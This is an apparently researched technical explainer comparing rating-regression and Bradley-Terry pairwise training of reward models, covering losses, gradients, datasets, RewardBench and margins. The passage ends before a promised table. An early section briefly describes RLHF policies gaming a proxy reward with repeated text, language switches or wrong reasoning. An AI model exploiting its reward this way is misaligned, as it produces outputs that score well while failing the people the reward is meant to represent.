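# Training reward models by squared-error regression on annotator ratings, compared with pairwise preference training

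## Ratings, pairwise choices and reward models

A reward model is a neural network that takes a prompt and a response and returns one number, the reward, which estimates how good people would judge the response to be. AI developers train it on a limited set of human judgements and then use its output in place of further ones, because training a language model by trial and error takes far more judgements than people can give. The judgements come in two main forms. An annotator may rate a single response on an ordered scale, most often from one to five, or choose the better of two responses to the same prompt, which gives a pairwise preference. Rating regression trains the reward model to predict the rating by minimising the squared error. Bradley-Terry training, the more common method, uses pairwise preferences and trains the model so that the difference between the two rewards predicts the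 annotator's choice.

Reward models trained on ratings and those trained on pairwise choices use nearly the same network. Developers start from a language model and replace its last layer, which produces probabilities for the next word, with a small layer that turns the model's internal state at the end of the response into a number. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, did this for InstructGPT, OpenAI's early instruction-following model. The largest language model they trained had 175 billion parameters, but they used a reward model with only 6 billion because it saved computation and because training a reward model at the full size could be unstable.

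### Three uses of the reward

The best-known use is reinforcement learning from human feedback. The language model under training, called the policy, writes a response to a prompt. The reward model scores the response, and the learning algorithm adjusts the policy so that high-scoring responses become more probable. Left alone, this process tends to go wrong, because the reward is only a proxy for what people want and the policy can find text that scores well for bad reasons. Lambert (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, lists repeated text, sudden switches of language and readable mathematical reasoning that ends in a wildly wrong answer. Developers therefore subtract a penalty for drifting away from the starting model, and the policy maximises the average of

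$$r_\theta(x,y) - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)}.$$

Here $x$ is the prompt, $y$ is the response, and $r_\theta(x,y)$ is the output of a reward model with weights $\theta$. The probability of the response is $\pi(y \mid x)$ under the current policy and $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)$ under the starting model. The positive number $\beta$ sets how strongly the formula penalizes drift from the starting model. The logarithm, averaged over the policy's own responses, is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence between the two models, a standard measure of how far apart two probability distributions are. Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022), in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, found that the reward rose roughly linearly with the square root of this divergence, so doubling the gain in reward took about four times the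 divergence. Because the formula weighs reward against drift, the size of the gap between two rewards matters here, as well as its sign.

Best of $n$ uses a reward model without changing the language model's weights. The language model writes $n$ responses to one prompt, the reward model scores them, and the user gets the one with the highest score. Only the order of the rewards within that prompt matters, so any reward model that ranks the $n$ responses the same way gives the same result.

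Developers also filter training data by scoring a large set of responses with a reward model and fine-tuning a language model on the best ones. They can select the best responses to each prompt or the best responses across all prompts. Lambert illustrates the difference with five prompts and four responses to each, from which he selects five responses in total. Taking the top response to each prompt gives rewards of 0.7, 0.8, 0.9, 0.8 and 0.6. Taking the top five from the whole pool keeps two responses to the third prompt and none to the fifth, whose best response scored 0.6. Selecting across prompts makes sense only if a reward of 0.6 on one prompt means the same as a reward of 0.6 on another.

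### One prompt, labelled twice

*HelpSteer2-Preference* (Wang, Bukharin and colleagues, 2024) reproduces part of the guidelines for annotators who worked on a dataset for NVIDIA, including an example that shows how ratings and pairwise choices differ. The prompt asks for a description of photosynthesis, how light intensity affects it, and how plants have adapted. Two responses are given, and both answer correctly. The first sets out the two stages of photosynthesis in a numbered list, then treats low and high light separately. The second covers much of the same ground in three short paragraphs.

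Suppose an annotator rates two responses to the same prompt separately on a five-point scale. On Lambert's sample scale, a 4 means the response is correct, clear and useful, and a 5 means it is also notably helpful. The annotator could easily give both responses a 4. The training set then gains two entries, each with the prompt, one response and the number 4.

The annotator then has to choose between the two responses. In the guidelines' sample answer, the first is slightly better because of its formatting and additional facts. The comparison adds one entry to the training set, consisting of the prompt, the chosen response and the rejected one.

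Neither entry can replace the other. The ratings show that both responses are good, but not which is better. The choice records which is better, but it would look the same in the data if both responses were poor. As Lambert points out, the chosen answer need not be correct. The two formats are easy to confuse because annotators often record a choice on a numbered scale too, for instance from 1 (the first response is much better) through 3 (a tie) to 5 (the second is much better). A number on this scale still compares two responses, whereas a rating applies to a single response.

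### The two losses

A loss is the quantity that training makes as small as possible. For rating regression it is

$$L_{\mathrm{reg}}(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{(x,y,s)}\left[\left(r_\theta(x,y) - s\right)^2\right],$$

where $s$ is the rating of response $y$ to prompt $x$, and $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over all the rated responses in the data.

The Bradley-Terry loss starts from a model of how people choose. It gives each item a hidden positive strength $p$ and sets the probability that a judge picks item $i$ over item $j$ at $p_i/(p_i+p_j)$. If one writes each strength as $e^{r}$, where $r$ can be any number, and divides the top and bottom of the fraction by $e^{r_i}$, the probability becomes $\sigma(r_i - r_j)$. The function $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$, called the sigmoid, turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1. The difference of two rewards is thus the log-odds that a person prefers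 the first response. Fitting the rewards by maximum likelihood, which means making the observed choices as probable as possible, gives

$$L_{\mathrm{BT}}(\theta) = -\,\mathbb{E}\left[\log \sigma(r_w - r_l)\right],$$

where $r_w$ is the model's reward for the response that the annotator chose, $r_l$ is its reward for the one that the annotator rejected, and the average runs over all the pairs.

In the photosynthesis example, suppose a half-trained reward model gives the first response 3.6 and the second 3.9. Both responses have ratings of 4, so the squared errors are 0.16 and 0.01. Training on these errors raises both rewards towards 4, the first more strongly. The Bradley-Terry loss depends only on the difference between the rewards, which is −0.3 and corresponds to a 43 per cent chance that a person picks the first response. The annotator did pick it, so the loss is about 0.85, and training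 reduces this loss by raising the first reward and lowering the second. Regression therefore raises the second response's reward because the response is good, while Bradley-Terry training lowers it because the other response is a little better.

### Where the two methods came from

Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published their model of paired comparisons in the statistics journal *Biometrika* in 1952. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, brought it to deep reinforcement learning. Contractors watched pairs of film clips, one to two seconds long, of simulated robots or Atari games, and said which clip showed the better behaviour. A network learned rewards from the answers, and an agent learned to earn those rewards. The paper likens them to Elo points in chess, where a difference in points predicts who will win. If a contractor called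 two clips equally good, the loss counted the answer as half a vote for each. The team also assumed that one answer in ten was random, because people go on making mistakes however large the difference between two clips. They chose comparisons mainly because they had found that people could compare consistently far more easily than they could score consistently. (They also tried squared-error regression, on simulated scores, and its standing against comparisons varied with the task.)

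Ouyang and colleagues trained the reward model for InstructGPT, a language model, on pairwise comparisons. Contractors ranked between four and nine responses to a prompt, and the team split each ranking into pairs, so a ranking of nine responses gave 36 pairs. Pairs from the same prompt often share responses, and the reward model overfitted when the team shuffled all the pairs into one dataset, so they processed the pairs from each prompt together. The contractors also rated overall quality from 1 to 7, but the team used those ratings to evaluate the finished models, not to train the reward model.

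Anthropic's assistant of the same year used the same kind of data. The company's later paper *Constitutional AI* (2022) describes each entry as a prompt, two responses from a model and a crowdworker's choice of the more helpful or more harmless one, depending on the task. The labelling screen had an eight-point scale for strength of preference, according to Lambert, but the training used only which response the crowdworker chose. Anthropic released over 160,000 of these pairs as HH-RLHF.

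Regression on ratings developed separately, in machine translation research. *Reliability and Learnability of Human Bandit Feedback for Sequence-to-Sequence Reinforcement Learning* (2018) aimed to train translation systems on real human "bandit" feedback, in which a person judges a translation without supplying the correct one. It also examined how closely a learned reward estimate could approximate the human scores. A later paper, *Offline Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback in Real-World Sequence-to-Sequence Tasks* (2020), raised the question of whether people give pairwise judgements or five-point ratings more reliably, and criticised the work on summarisation and language modelling for adopting pairwise preferences without checking their reliability.

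NVIDIA has been the main proponent of regression for chat assistants. Its SteerLM method steers a language model by scores on several attributes of a response, so it needs a network that can predict those scores. NVIDIA released the data for this, HelpSteer, in late 2023. It has 10,000 prompts with four responses each, and one annotator rated each response for helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity on five-step scales. With a single annotator per response, one person's mistake or strictness directly affected the label. HelpSteer2, released in June 2024, has two responses to each of 10,000 prompts from real use, with three to five annotators per response. NVIDIA dropped the outlying ratings and averaged the rest, which assumes, among other things, that annotators use the scale in the same way. The ratings in the data run from 0 to 4, and a helpfulness rating of 4 means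 perfectly helpful.

By 2024, both methods had prominent users. Wang and colleagues' conference slides list InstructGPT, Anthropic's HH-RLHF and Meta's Llama 3 under Bradley-Terry. They list two models under regression: Nemotron-4-340B-Reward, which NVIDIA trained on HelpSteer2, and ArmoRM, an eight-billion-parameter model from the RLHFlow project.

### RewardBench and the problem of unmatched data

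Most claims that one reward model beats another rest on RewardBench, a public test of 2,985 tasks. Each task has a prompt, a chosen response and a rejected one, and the reward model passes if it gives the chosen response the higher reward. Guessing would score 50 per cent. The tasks fall into four categories, as Wang and colleagues describe them:

| Category | What the reward model has to tell apart |
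|---|---|
| Chat | a good response from a bad one, in general conversation |
| Chat-Hard | a great response from a merely good one |
| Safety | a refusal from a compliant answer, after an unsafe request |
| Reasoning | a correct answer from an incorrect one, in mathematics and code |

The overall score is the mean of the four accuracies. Some of the labels in Chat-Hard come from the language model GPT-4 rather than from people, which can favour reward models trained on data from GPT-4. A more basic limit is that RewardBench only measures accuracy within a prompt, which best of $n$ depends on. A reward model could score perfectly and still give inflated rewards to every response on one topic, which would distort selection across prompts.

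At first, a high RewardBench score was also weak evidence about the training method, because each method needs its own kind of data and nobody had yet released good data of both kinds for the same responses. A model trained on choices from HH-RLHF and one trained on ratings from HelpSteer2 differed in their prompts, responses and annotators as well as in their loss. Wang and colleagues report that Llama-3-70B models trained on HH-RLHF or on the first HelpSteer scored no higher than 60 per cent on Chat-Hard, while the same model trained on HelpSteer2 scored above 80. HH-RLHF contains choices and both HelpSteer sets contain ratings, so on these figures the quality of the dataset matters more than its format.

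Ratings and pairwise choices cannot be reliably converted into each other. A developer can turn ratings into choices by taking the higher-rated response as the winner, as others have done with UltraFeedback, a set of 64,000 prompts whose responses GPT-4 had rated. But two responses with equal ratings produce no winner, even where an annotator would have clearly preferred one. Wang and colleagues found in early experiments that such converted data worked comparatively poorly for Bradley-Terry training. Turning choices into ratings is even harder, because a choice alone does not show whether the winner deserved a 5 or a 2.

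Researchers lacked a set of responses that annotators had both rated and compared, but NVIDIA had already collected one. The HelpSteer2 annotators had rated the two responses to each prompt, then chosen between them and marked the preference as slight, clear or strong. NVIDIA released these choices in October 2024 as HelpSteer2-Preference, with 7,118 pairs left after cleaning, and the best versions of the two methods performed almost equally well on this data. However, an annotator who has just given one response a 4 and the other a 3 may feel bound to choose the first, so the choices probably agree with the ratings more than choices from people who only compared the responses would.

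## What squared-error regression on ratings learns

Squared error alone makes a reward model learn to predict the average rating a response would get, but which average it learns depends on how developers process the ratings before training.

### From several ratings to one target

Wang, Dong and colleagues (2024) describe in *HelpSteer2* how they prepared NVIDIA's second ratings dataset. Three annotators first rated each response. If their helpfulness ratings differed by more than two points, two more annotators rated it, so a response received 3.41 ratings on average. The team kept only the three ratings in closest agreement. Scale AI, which supplied the annotators, also removed the work of people who consistently disagreed with the rest. Finally, the team dropped every prompt where the remaining ratings of either response differed by more than two points, which removed about a tenth of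 the data. Altogether, the filters removed about half of all annotations and left 21,362 rated responses.

Keeping only the ratings that agree most closely can change the regression target substantially. Suppose five annotators rate a response 1, 1, 4, 4 and 5. Their mean is 3, but the three closest ratings are 4, 4 and 5, with a mean of 4.33. If the two low ratings were careless, 4.33 is the better target. But if those two annotators had spotted a factual error that the others missed, the reward model will learn that an inaccurate response is good.

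The filters made the labels more consistent. The team measured inter-rater agreement with a weighted form of Cohen's kappa, which is 0 when raters agree no more than expected by chance and 1 when they agree completely. For helpfulness, it rose from 0.465 in the first batches to 0.706 after clearer guidelines and Scale AI's checks, and to 0.791 after the final cut. Part of the last rise is automatic, because removing the responses on which raters differ most raises agreement on the rest.

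Some developers also round the average. In HelpSteer2-Preference, Wang and colleagues averaged the three closest preference scores and rounded the result to a whole number. Rounding ratings this way would turn both 4, 4, 4 and 4, 4, 5 into a 4, losing the third of a point between their averages.

Another common step is to standardise the ratings by subtracting the dataset's mean and dividing by its standard deviation. HelpSteer2's helpfulness ratings have a mean of 2.87 and a standard deviation of 1.27 on the 0-to-4 scale, so a rating of 4 would become 0.89 and a rating of 0 would become −2.26. This only changes the units, because every rating goes through the same formula. But subtracting each prompt's own mean would make a prompt with two terrible responses look the same in the data as a prompt with two excellent ones.

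### One output or five

The small layer that produces the reward is linear. It takes the network's internal state at the end of the response, a long list of numbers $h$, multiplies each number by a weight, and adds up the results and a constant, which gives the reward $r = w \cdot h + b$. To predict several attributes, developers give each attribute its own weights and constant, usually called a head, on top of the same internal state. The loss then adds up the squared errors:

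$$L(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{(x,y,s)}\left[\sum_{k=1}^{K}\left(w_k \cdot h_\theta(x,y) + b_k - s_k\right)^2\right],$$

where $s_k$ is the rating for attribute $k$. HelpSteer2 has the same five attributes as the first HelpSteer.

The formula gives the five attributes equal weight, but attributes whose ratings vary more contribute more to training. A head that always outputs its attribute's mean has an average squared error equal to the variance of the ratings. In HelpSteer2 this variance is about 1.61 for helpfulness and for correctness, 0.57 for verbosity, 0.49 for complexity and 0.42 for coherence. Helpfulness and correctness therefore account for more than two thirds of such a model's total error. These two are also nearly the same attribute, with a correlation of 0.943.

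A developer has to combine the five outputs into one number before using them to rank responses or train a policy. Wang, Dong and colleagues computed this number as 0.65 times helpfulness plus 0.8 times correctness plus 0.45 times coherence. They chose the weights that best separated chosen from rejected responses on RewardBench prompts, so a RewardBench score computed with these weights would be somewhat inflated.

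They argued that the extra attributes improve the reward model. Longer responses tend to be more helpful, so a model trained only on which response annotators preferred may learn to reward length for its own sake, whereas a model that must also predict verbosity can learn to distinguish length from helpfulness. The argument is plausible, but the later HelpSteer2-Preference experiments give it little support. Wang and colleagues trained one model on all five attributes and another on helpfulness alone, and the helpfulness model scored slightly higher on RewardBench, at 93.0 against 92.4. The five-attribute model scored higher only on the Chat-Hard category. Its clearer advantage is that a developer can see why a response scored low, for instance because it was incorrect.

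A rating head and a Bradley-Terry head can also share one internal state. *Bradley–Terry and Multi-Objective Reward Modeling Are Complementary* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) trained both at once by adding the two losses. The experiment used a seven-billion-parameter Mistral model, HelpSteer2 ratings and 40,000 preference pairs from another dataset. The jointly trained rating heads scored 79.9 on RewardBench, compared with 66.0 for rating heads trained on HelpSteer2 alone. The joint model was trained on more data as well as with a second loss, so the experiment does not separate the two effects.

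### Why the best output is the mean

Take one response $y$ to one prompt $x$, and imagine every annotator in the pool rating it. Let $m$ be the mean of those ratings and $v$ their variance. If the reward model outputs $r$, its expected squared error is

$$\mathbb{E}\left[(r-s)^2 \mid x,y\right] = (r-m)^2 + v.$$

This follows from writing $r-s$ as $(r-m)+(m-s)$ and squaring. The cross term averages to zero because the ratings' deviations from their mean average to zero. Of the remaining terms, only $(r-m)^2$ depends on the model's output, and it is smallest when $r=m$. The other term averages to the variance $v$, which adds to the loss but does not affect which output is best.

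A response that everyone rates 3 and a response that half the annotators rate 1 and half rate 5 have the same ideal reward, because both have a mean rating of 3. The mean reveals much about the spread only near the ends of the scale. For example, a response can have a mean of 5 only if everyone rated it 5.

If the model is trained on every separate rating instead of the mean, it still does not learn how much annotators disagree. When $K$ annotators rate a response, the sum of the squared errors against their separate ratings is $K$ times the squared error against their mean, plus a constant, so the best output is the same. The only difference is that a response with five ratings counts for more in training than a response with three.

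Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Diverging Preferences*, tested whether reward models retain any information about annotator disagreement in practice. They obtained HelpSteer2's individual ratings, including the contested cases that NVIDIA had left out, and trained eight-billion-parameter Llama 3 models both on combined ratings and on every rating separately. They then used a small gap between the rewards for two responses to identify pairs on which annotators had seriously disagreed. The score is the probability that this method ranks a random contested pair as more contested than a random uncontested one, so guessing gives 0.5. The regression model scored 0.488 with combined ratings and 0.481 with separate ones. Bradley-Terry models scored about the same, at 0.482 and 0.489.

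Part of the reason is that the regression model's score gaps suggested a clear winner even in pairs where annotators disagreed. When the model was trained on combined ratings, its average gap was 1.57 points where annotators agreed on a winner and 1.34 where they strongly disagreed.

The same experiment shows that the text partly predicts disagreement among annotators. The researchers trained another model to output the probability of each of the five ratings, and flagged responses that it predicted were likely to receive both 1s and 5s. This model scored 0.648 at finding contested pairs. It picked the response that annotators preferred 65.9 per cent of the time, against 66.9 and 67.5 per cent for the two regression models, a difference small enough to be noise on 500 test pairs. Developers can therefore use the same ratings to predict some of the disagreement, but they need a model that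 outputs more than one number per response.

A real network also can't always predict a response's mean rating, because it may be unable to tell some responses apart. Suppose it cannot check a certain kind of historical date. If half the answers with such dates are right and earn a 5, and the other half are wrong and earn a 1, the network minimizes squared error by predicting 3 for all of them. A reward of 3 can therefore mean that the response is mediocre, that annotators disagree about it, or that the network cannot judge it.

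### How each method changes the rewards

The gradient of a loss with respect to a reward is the rate at which the loss changes as the reward rises. Training moves the reward in the opposite direction, and the larger the gradient, the harder the push. For a response with rating $s$, the squared error has the gradient

$$\frac{\partial L_{\mathrm{reg}}}{\partial r} = 2(r-s).$$

The push is proportional to the error, and it disappears when the reward reaches the rating. For a pair with the gap $d = r_w - r_l$ between the chosen and the rejected response, the Bradley-Terry loss has the gradients

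$$\frac{\partial L_{\mathrm{BT}}}{\partial r_w} = -(1-\sigma(d)), \qquad \frac{\partial L_{\mathrm{BT}}}{\partial r_l} = 1-\sigma(d).$$

Pairwise training pushes the chosen response's reward up and the other response's reward down with equal strength, and both pushes weaken as the gap between the rewards widens. The next table compares the two methods on a pair of responses rated 4 and 2, whose rewards average 3. It shows the upward push on the response rated 4, which the annotator also chose.

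| Gap between the two rewards | Push from regression | Push from Bradley-Terry training |
|---|---|---|
| −1 (wrong order) | 3 | 0.73 |
| 0 | 2 | 0.50 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.27 |
| 2 | 0 | 0.12 |
| 4 | −2 | 0.02 |

The two columns have different units, so only the pattern within each one matters. Regression stops at a gap of 2 and pulls the rewards back together if they go past it. When every annotator picks the same response, Bradley-Terry training keeps widening the gap, though ever more weakly, because no finite gap minimises the loss. When votes are split, a finite gap does minimise it. For example, if three annotators in four pick the first response, the best gap is $\log 3$, or about 1.1. Most pairs have only one label, so in practice the gap stays finite because training ends and because similar pairs pull the other way.

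*The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) calls the weighting by $1-\sigma(d)$ implicit hard-example mining, since it concentrates training on pairs that the model has not yet separated. The weight is one half when the rewards are equal and approaches 1 for pairs that the model confidently puts in the wrong order, so the largest gradients are at those pairs rather than at pairs with similar rewards, where the guide places them.

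These pushes act on rewards, but training can change a reward only through weights that all responses share. *When Distance Distracts* (Xie, Bai and colleagues, 2025) shows that in Bradley-Terry training, the size of the update to the final linear layer is $1-\sigma(d)$ times the distance between the internal states of the two responses. Two programs that differ in one faulty line have almost the same internal state, so the update is weak even when the model prefers the faulty program. On RewardBench, pairs in the Reasoning category were closest together and produced the smallest gradients. Some models gained more than five points on Reasoning when each pair's loss was rescaled to offset the distance.

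Regression has a similar weakness, though the paper does not examine it. For two responses with errors $e_1$ and $e_2$ and internal states $h_1$ and $h_2$, the gradient for the final layer is proportional to

$$e_1h_1+e_2h_2 = \frac{e_1+e_2}{2}\,(h_1+h_2) + \frac{e_1-e_2}{2}\,(h_1-h_2).$$

The first part corrects the error that the two rewards share, and it stays large however similar the responses are. The second part corrects the gap between the rewards, and it shrinks when the responses are similar, as the Bradley-Terry update does. Regression should therefore quickly correct predictions that are too high or too low for both programs, but be slower to learn which program is better. Bradley-Terry training makes only the second kind of update. The constant $b$ in the final layer cancels out of the reward difference, so the loss never adjusts it.

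### The prompt offset

The same division appears in the loss itself. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski (2026), in *Poolwise*, use it to study how reward models select data across prompts. Take $n$ responses to one prompt, with rewards $r_j$, ratings $s_j$ and errors $e_j = r_j - s_j$. Let $\bar r$, $\bar s$ and $\bar e$ be their averages, so that $\bar e = \bar r - \bar s$. Writing each error as $(e_j-\bar e)+\bar e$ and squaring gives

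$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_j e_j^2 = \frac{1}{n}\sum_j (e_j-\bar e)^2 + (\bar r-\bar s)^2,$$

because the cross terms add up to zero. The first term on the right is the within-prompt error. It depends only on how the responses compare with one another. The second is the squared error of the prompt's mean, which compares the average reward with the average rating.

Suppose two responses have ratings of 4 and 2, and the annotator chose the first. The losses for four sets of predictions are:

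| Predicted rewards | Within-prompt error | Squared error of the mean | Regression loss | Bradley-Terry loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3.5 and 2.5 | 0.25 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.313 |
| 4.5 and 3.5 | 0.25 | 1 | 1.25 | 0.313 |
| 4 and 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.127 |
| 5 and 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.018 |

Between the first row and the second, both predictions rise by 1. The regression loss rises from 0.25 to 1.25, and the whole increase comes from the error of the mean. The Bradley-Terry loss stays at 0.313, because the gap is still 1. (The last two rows show the difference in stopping points again, since the exact ratings have zero regression loss but a higher Bradley-Terry loss than the exaggerated predictions of 5 and 1.)

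Adding any prompt offset $c(x)$ to the rewards of all responses to prompt $x$ leaves the Bradley-Terry loss unchanged, because the offset cancels from every difference between rewards. A developer could raise every reward on cooking prompts by 10 and lower every reward on law prompts by 10, and the reward model would fit the annotators' choices exactly as well as before. Wang, Dong and colleagues concluded that a Bradley-Terry reward of 4 on one prompt need not mean a better response than a reward of 2 on another. Regression does determine the offset for each prompt in the training data, because its loss is lowest when $c(x) = \bar s - \bar r$, the amount that makes the average reward equal the average rating.

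A good fit to the ratings guarantees a good fit to the gaps between them. Zhang, Liu and colleagues prove a bound of this kind. The error in the predicted gap between two responses is at most the square root of twice the sum of their squared errors. In the first row of the table, that sum is 0.5, so the bound is 1, and the gap is off by 1. The reverse doesn't hold, since a model that rated both responses 100 points too high would get the gap exactly right but have an enormous squared error.

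The Bradley-Terry loss does not determine the network's average reward for each prompt, so it never corrects that average when it is wrong. The average need not be random, though. The network computes all its rewards with the same weights, so what it learns about good and bad responses within prompts also influences the average.

Regression sets each prompt's offset to the average rating of its responses, but that average may hold little information. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski estimate that differences between prompts account for only about 2 per cent of the variation in HelpSteer2's helpfulness ratings, with a margin of error that includes zero. In the first HelpSteer, the figure is 24 per cent. Regression on HelpSteer2 therefore mostly teaches the model that the average response is about equally good for every prompt.

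A prompt's mean rating also depends on how strict its raters are. HelpSteer2's annotators rated the two responses to a prompt one after the other. If a strict group takes half a point off both, the gap between the ratings stays the same, but the prompt's average falls by half a point, and the reward model learns that lower average.

The mean rating for each prompt fixes the model's offset on that prompt. A developer could remove this constraint and still use squared error by training only on the difference between two ratings for the same prompt, which keeps only the within-prompt error. As in ordinary regression, the model would learn to match the gap between the ratings and not widen it further, but its prompt offset would be as free as in Bradley-Terry training. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski trained models this way, as well as models that learned either the correct prompt means or means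 shuffled between prompts. Learning the correct means led to better selection across prompts.

### Outliers, crowded scales and few raters

A single careless rating can do a lot of damage in regression because the gradient grows with the error. If a model predicts 4.5 for a good response that the annotator mistakenly rated 1, the gradient is 7, compared with 1 for an ordinary error of half a point. In Bradley-Terry training, the gradient from a choice recorded the wrong way round never exceeds 1, which is only twice the gradient for a pair with equal rewards.

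Averaging several ratings reduces the effect of a careless one but doesn't remove it. Ratings of 5, 5 and 1 have a mean of 3.67, so the careless 1 lowers the response's score by 1.33 points. If developers minimised the absolute error instead of the squared error, the best output would be the median, which is still 5. NVIDIA kept the squared error and relied on filtering, which was impossible with the first HelpSteer because each response had only one rating.

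Ratings crowded at the top of the scale give regression little to learn from. Coherence in HelpSteer2 averages 3.64 out of 4, because modern language models rarely write incoherent text. A head that outputs 3.64 for every response has a mean squared error of 0.42, which leaves little for training to reduce, and the few incoherent responses provide most of the signal. Raters also agreed far less about coherence than about helpfulness, with a kappa for coherence of 0.428 after filtering, so some of the remaining variation is noise.

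For helpfulness, crowding makes it hard to tell good responses from excellent ones. If four of five annotators rate one response 5 on the one-to-five scale and the fifth rates it 4, while all five rate a better response 5, the means are 4.8 and 5. Regression will learn a gap of 0.2 even if most people would choose the second response when they saw the two together. In the extreme case, the scores tie and regression trains the model to give both responses the same reward. This happens in nearly three in ten of HelpSteer2's training pairs, since Wang, Dong and colleagues found different helpfulness scores in only 7,221 of roughly 10,100. A developer who used the same data for Bradley-Terry training would leave the tied pairs out, and the model would be free to give the two responses different rewards.

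If raters' errors are random, having fewer raters makes each target noisier but does not change the score that regression estimates. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski put the reliability of a three-rater average in HelpSteer2's training data at 0.73, which means that about 73 per cent of the variation in these averages reflects real differences between responses and the rest depends on who rated them. The helpfulness scores have a variance of 1.61, so even a perfect reward model would have a mean squared error of about 0.44 against them. With one rater per response, the noise variance would be three times as large, and the lowest achievable error would be about 1.3. A large network trained on such data for several passes can start to memorise the noise, which is one reason NVIDIA trained for only two passes and kept the version with the lowest error on held-out ratings.

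A developer with a budget for 30,000 ratings can collect one for each of 30,000 responses or three for each of 10,000. Which is better cannot be determined from the mathematics alone. Averaging three ratings reduces the noise in each response's score, but the network also averages out noise across similar responses, and more responses give it more to learn from. Training on HelpSteer2 gave a higher Chat-Hard score than training on the first HelpSteer, but this is only weak evidence for using more raters, since HelpSteer2 also had more varied prompts, responses from stronger models and better guidelines.

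## What a reward margin means under each method

The reward margin between two responses A and B to the same prompt is $d = r_\theta(x,y_A) - r_\theta(x,y_B)$. Under either method, a positive margin means that the reward model ranks A above B. The margin is measured in rating points after regression and in log-odds after Bradley-Terry training. The two methods can produce margins with opposite signs even with the same annotators.

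### Rating points and log-odds

In rating regression, the ideal reward is the mean rating, so the ideal margin is the difference between two mean ratings. A margin of 1 means that annotators would rate response A one point higher than response B on average. On a one-to-five scale, the largest ideal margin is 4, which occurs when everyone rates one response 5 and the other 1. The linear output layer can produce larger margins, but a network trained on ratings rarely predicts far outside their range.

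In Bradley-Terry training, the margin is the log-odds that an annotator picks A over B. The sigmoid converts it to a probability. A margin of 0 means 50 per cent, 1 means 73 per cent, 2 means 88 per cent and 4 means 98 per cent. Each extra point multiplies the odds by about 2.7. The margin has no upper limit, because the probability can approach 1 without reaching it.

A simple model of judgement connects these log-odds to quality. Suppose the responses have true qualities $q_A$ and $q_B$, and an annotator perceives the gap between them with a random error $\varepsilon$. The annotator picks A whenever $q_A - q_B + \varepsilon$ is positive. If $\varepsilon$ follows a logistic distribution, a bell curve with slightly heavier tails than the normal one, and $s$ is its scale, then

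$$P(\text{A chosen}) = \sigma\!\left(\frac{q_A-q_B}{s}\right), \qquad\text{so}\qquad d = \frac{q_A-q_B}{s}.$$

*Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) derives the Bradley-Terry model from a related assumption, that the perceived quality of each response follows a Gumbel distribution with a fixed scale. The difference between two independent Gumbel variables with the same scale follows a logistic distribution, so the two assumptions lead to the same formula.

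The Bradley-Terry margin divides the quality gap by the noise $s$, so it mixes the size of a difference with how consistently people notice it. Two answers to a sum might differ by one rating point in quality because one has a small slip, which nearly everyone spots, so that $s$ is 0.5. Two long legal analyses might differ by three points but be so hard to judge that $s$ is 1.5. Both pairs have a Bradley-Terry margin of 2, and annotators pick the better response 88 per cent of the time in each. Ideal regression would give margins of 1 and 3, if rating errors average out. Choices alone can't separate the quality gap from the noise, because doubling both leaves every choice probability unchanged.

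### Unanimous and divided annotators

Suppose every annotator rates A 4 and B 3, and everyone who compares them picks A. The regression margin is 1, but the Bradley-Terry loss has no finite optimum because the choice is unanimous. If a few annotators pick B, the best margin is finite but depends heavily on what fraction do. It is $\log 9$, or about 2.2, if one in ten picks B, and $\log 99$, or about 4.6, if one in a hundred does.

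If everyone had given A a 5 and B a 1 instead, the regression margin would have been 4, but their pairwise choices would have been the same.

Now suppose the prompt asks for a program. A is an excellent program that runs only on Linux, and B is a mediocre one that runs anywhere. The 40 per cent of annotators who use Linux rate A 5, the other 60 per cent rate it 2, and everybody rates B 3. The mean rating of A is $0.4 \times 5 + 0.6 \times 2 = 3.2$, so the regression margin is 0.2 in favour of A. If annotators pick the response they rated higher, 40 per cent pick A, and the Bradley-Terry margin is

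$$\log\frac{0.4}{0.6} \approx -0.405,$$

which favours B. Both reward models fit their data perfectly, yet they rank the responses in opposite orders.

The example isn't unusual, because the same vote share can occur with very different average rating gaps. If annotators always rate their preferred response at least one point higher, a 40 per cent vote for A is compatible with any average gap from −2 to +1 points. The gap is −2 when A's supporters prefer it by one point and its opponents prefer B by four, and +1 when A's supporters prefer it by four points and its opponents prefer B by one. Similarly, an average gap of 0.2 in favour of A is possible with only 24 per cent of annotators preferring A, if they prefer it by four points and everyone else prefers B by one.

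Which margin is more useful depends on what the developer wants the reward to measure. Under pairwise training, a majority with a mild preference can outvote a minority with a strong one. Regression averages the ratings, which gives the minority's stronger preferences more weight. But the average only makes sense if a two-point gap from one annotator is worth twice a one-point gap from another, an assumption that isn't needed to calculate a vote share.

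Disagreement between annotators also changes what $s$ means. In the Linux example, each annotator chooses consistently, and a Linux user would pick A every time. The 60–40 split comes entirely from differences between people, but it produces the same Bradley-Terry loss as a single annotator who picks B six times in ten.

### Adding the strength of preference

Annotators often record how strongly they prefer a response, and developers have tried two ways of putting this strength, $m$, into the Bradley-Terry loss. Margin Bradley-Terry subtracts it inside the sigmoid, and scaled Bradley-Terry multiplies the whole loss by it:

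$$L_{\mathrm{margin}} = -\log \sigma(r_w-r_l-m), \qquad L_{\mathrm{scaled}} = -m\log \sigma(r_w-r_l).$$

The margin loss comes from Meta's *Llama 2* (2023), which tested two sets of values for $m$. In the larger set, $m$ is 3 for "significantly better", 2 for "better", 1 for "slightly better" and 0 for "negligibly better" or unsure. Lambert also describes using the gap between two ratings, so that a 5 against a 2 gives $m = 3$. Wang and colleagues introduced the scaled loss with HelpSteer2-Preference, where $m$ runs from 1 for a slight preference to 3 for a strong one. The scaled loss has the same effect as including a pair with a strong preference three times in the training data.

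The table shows how hard each loss pushes the chosen response's reward upwards when the annotator's preference is strong ($m = 3$).

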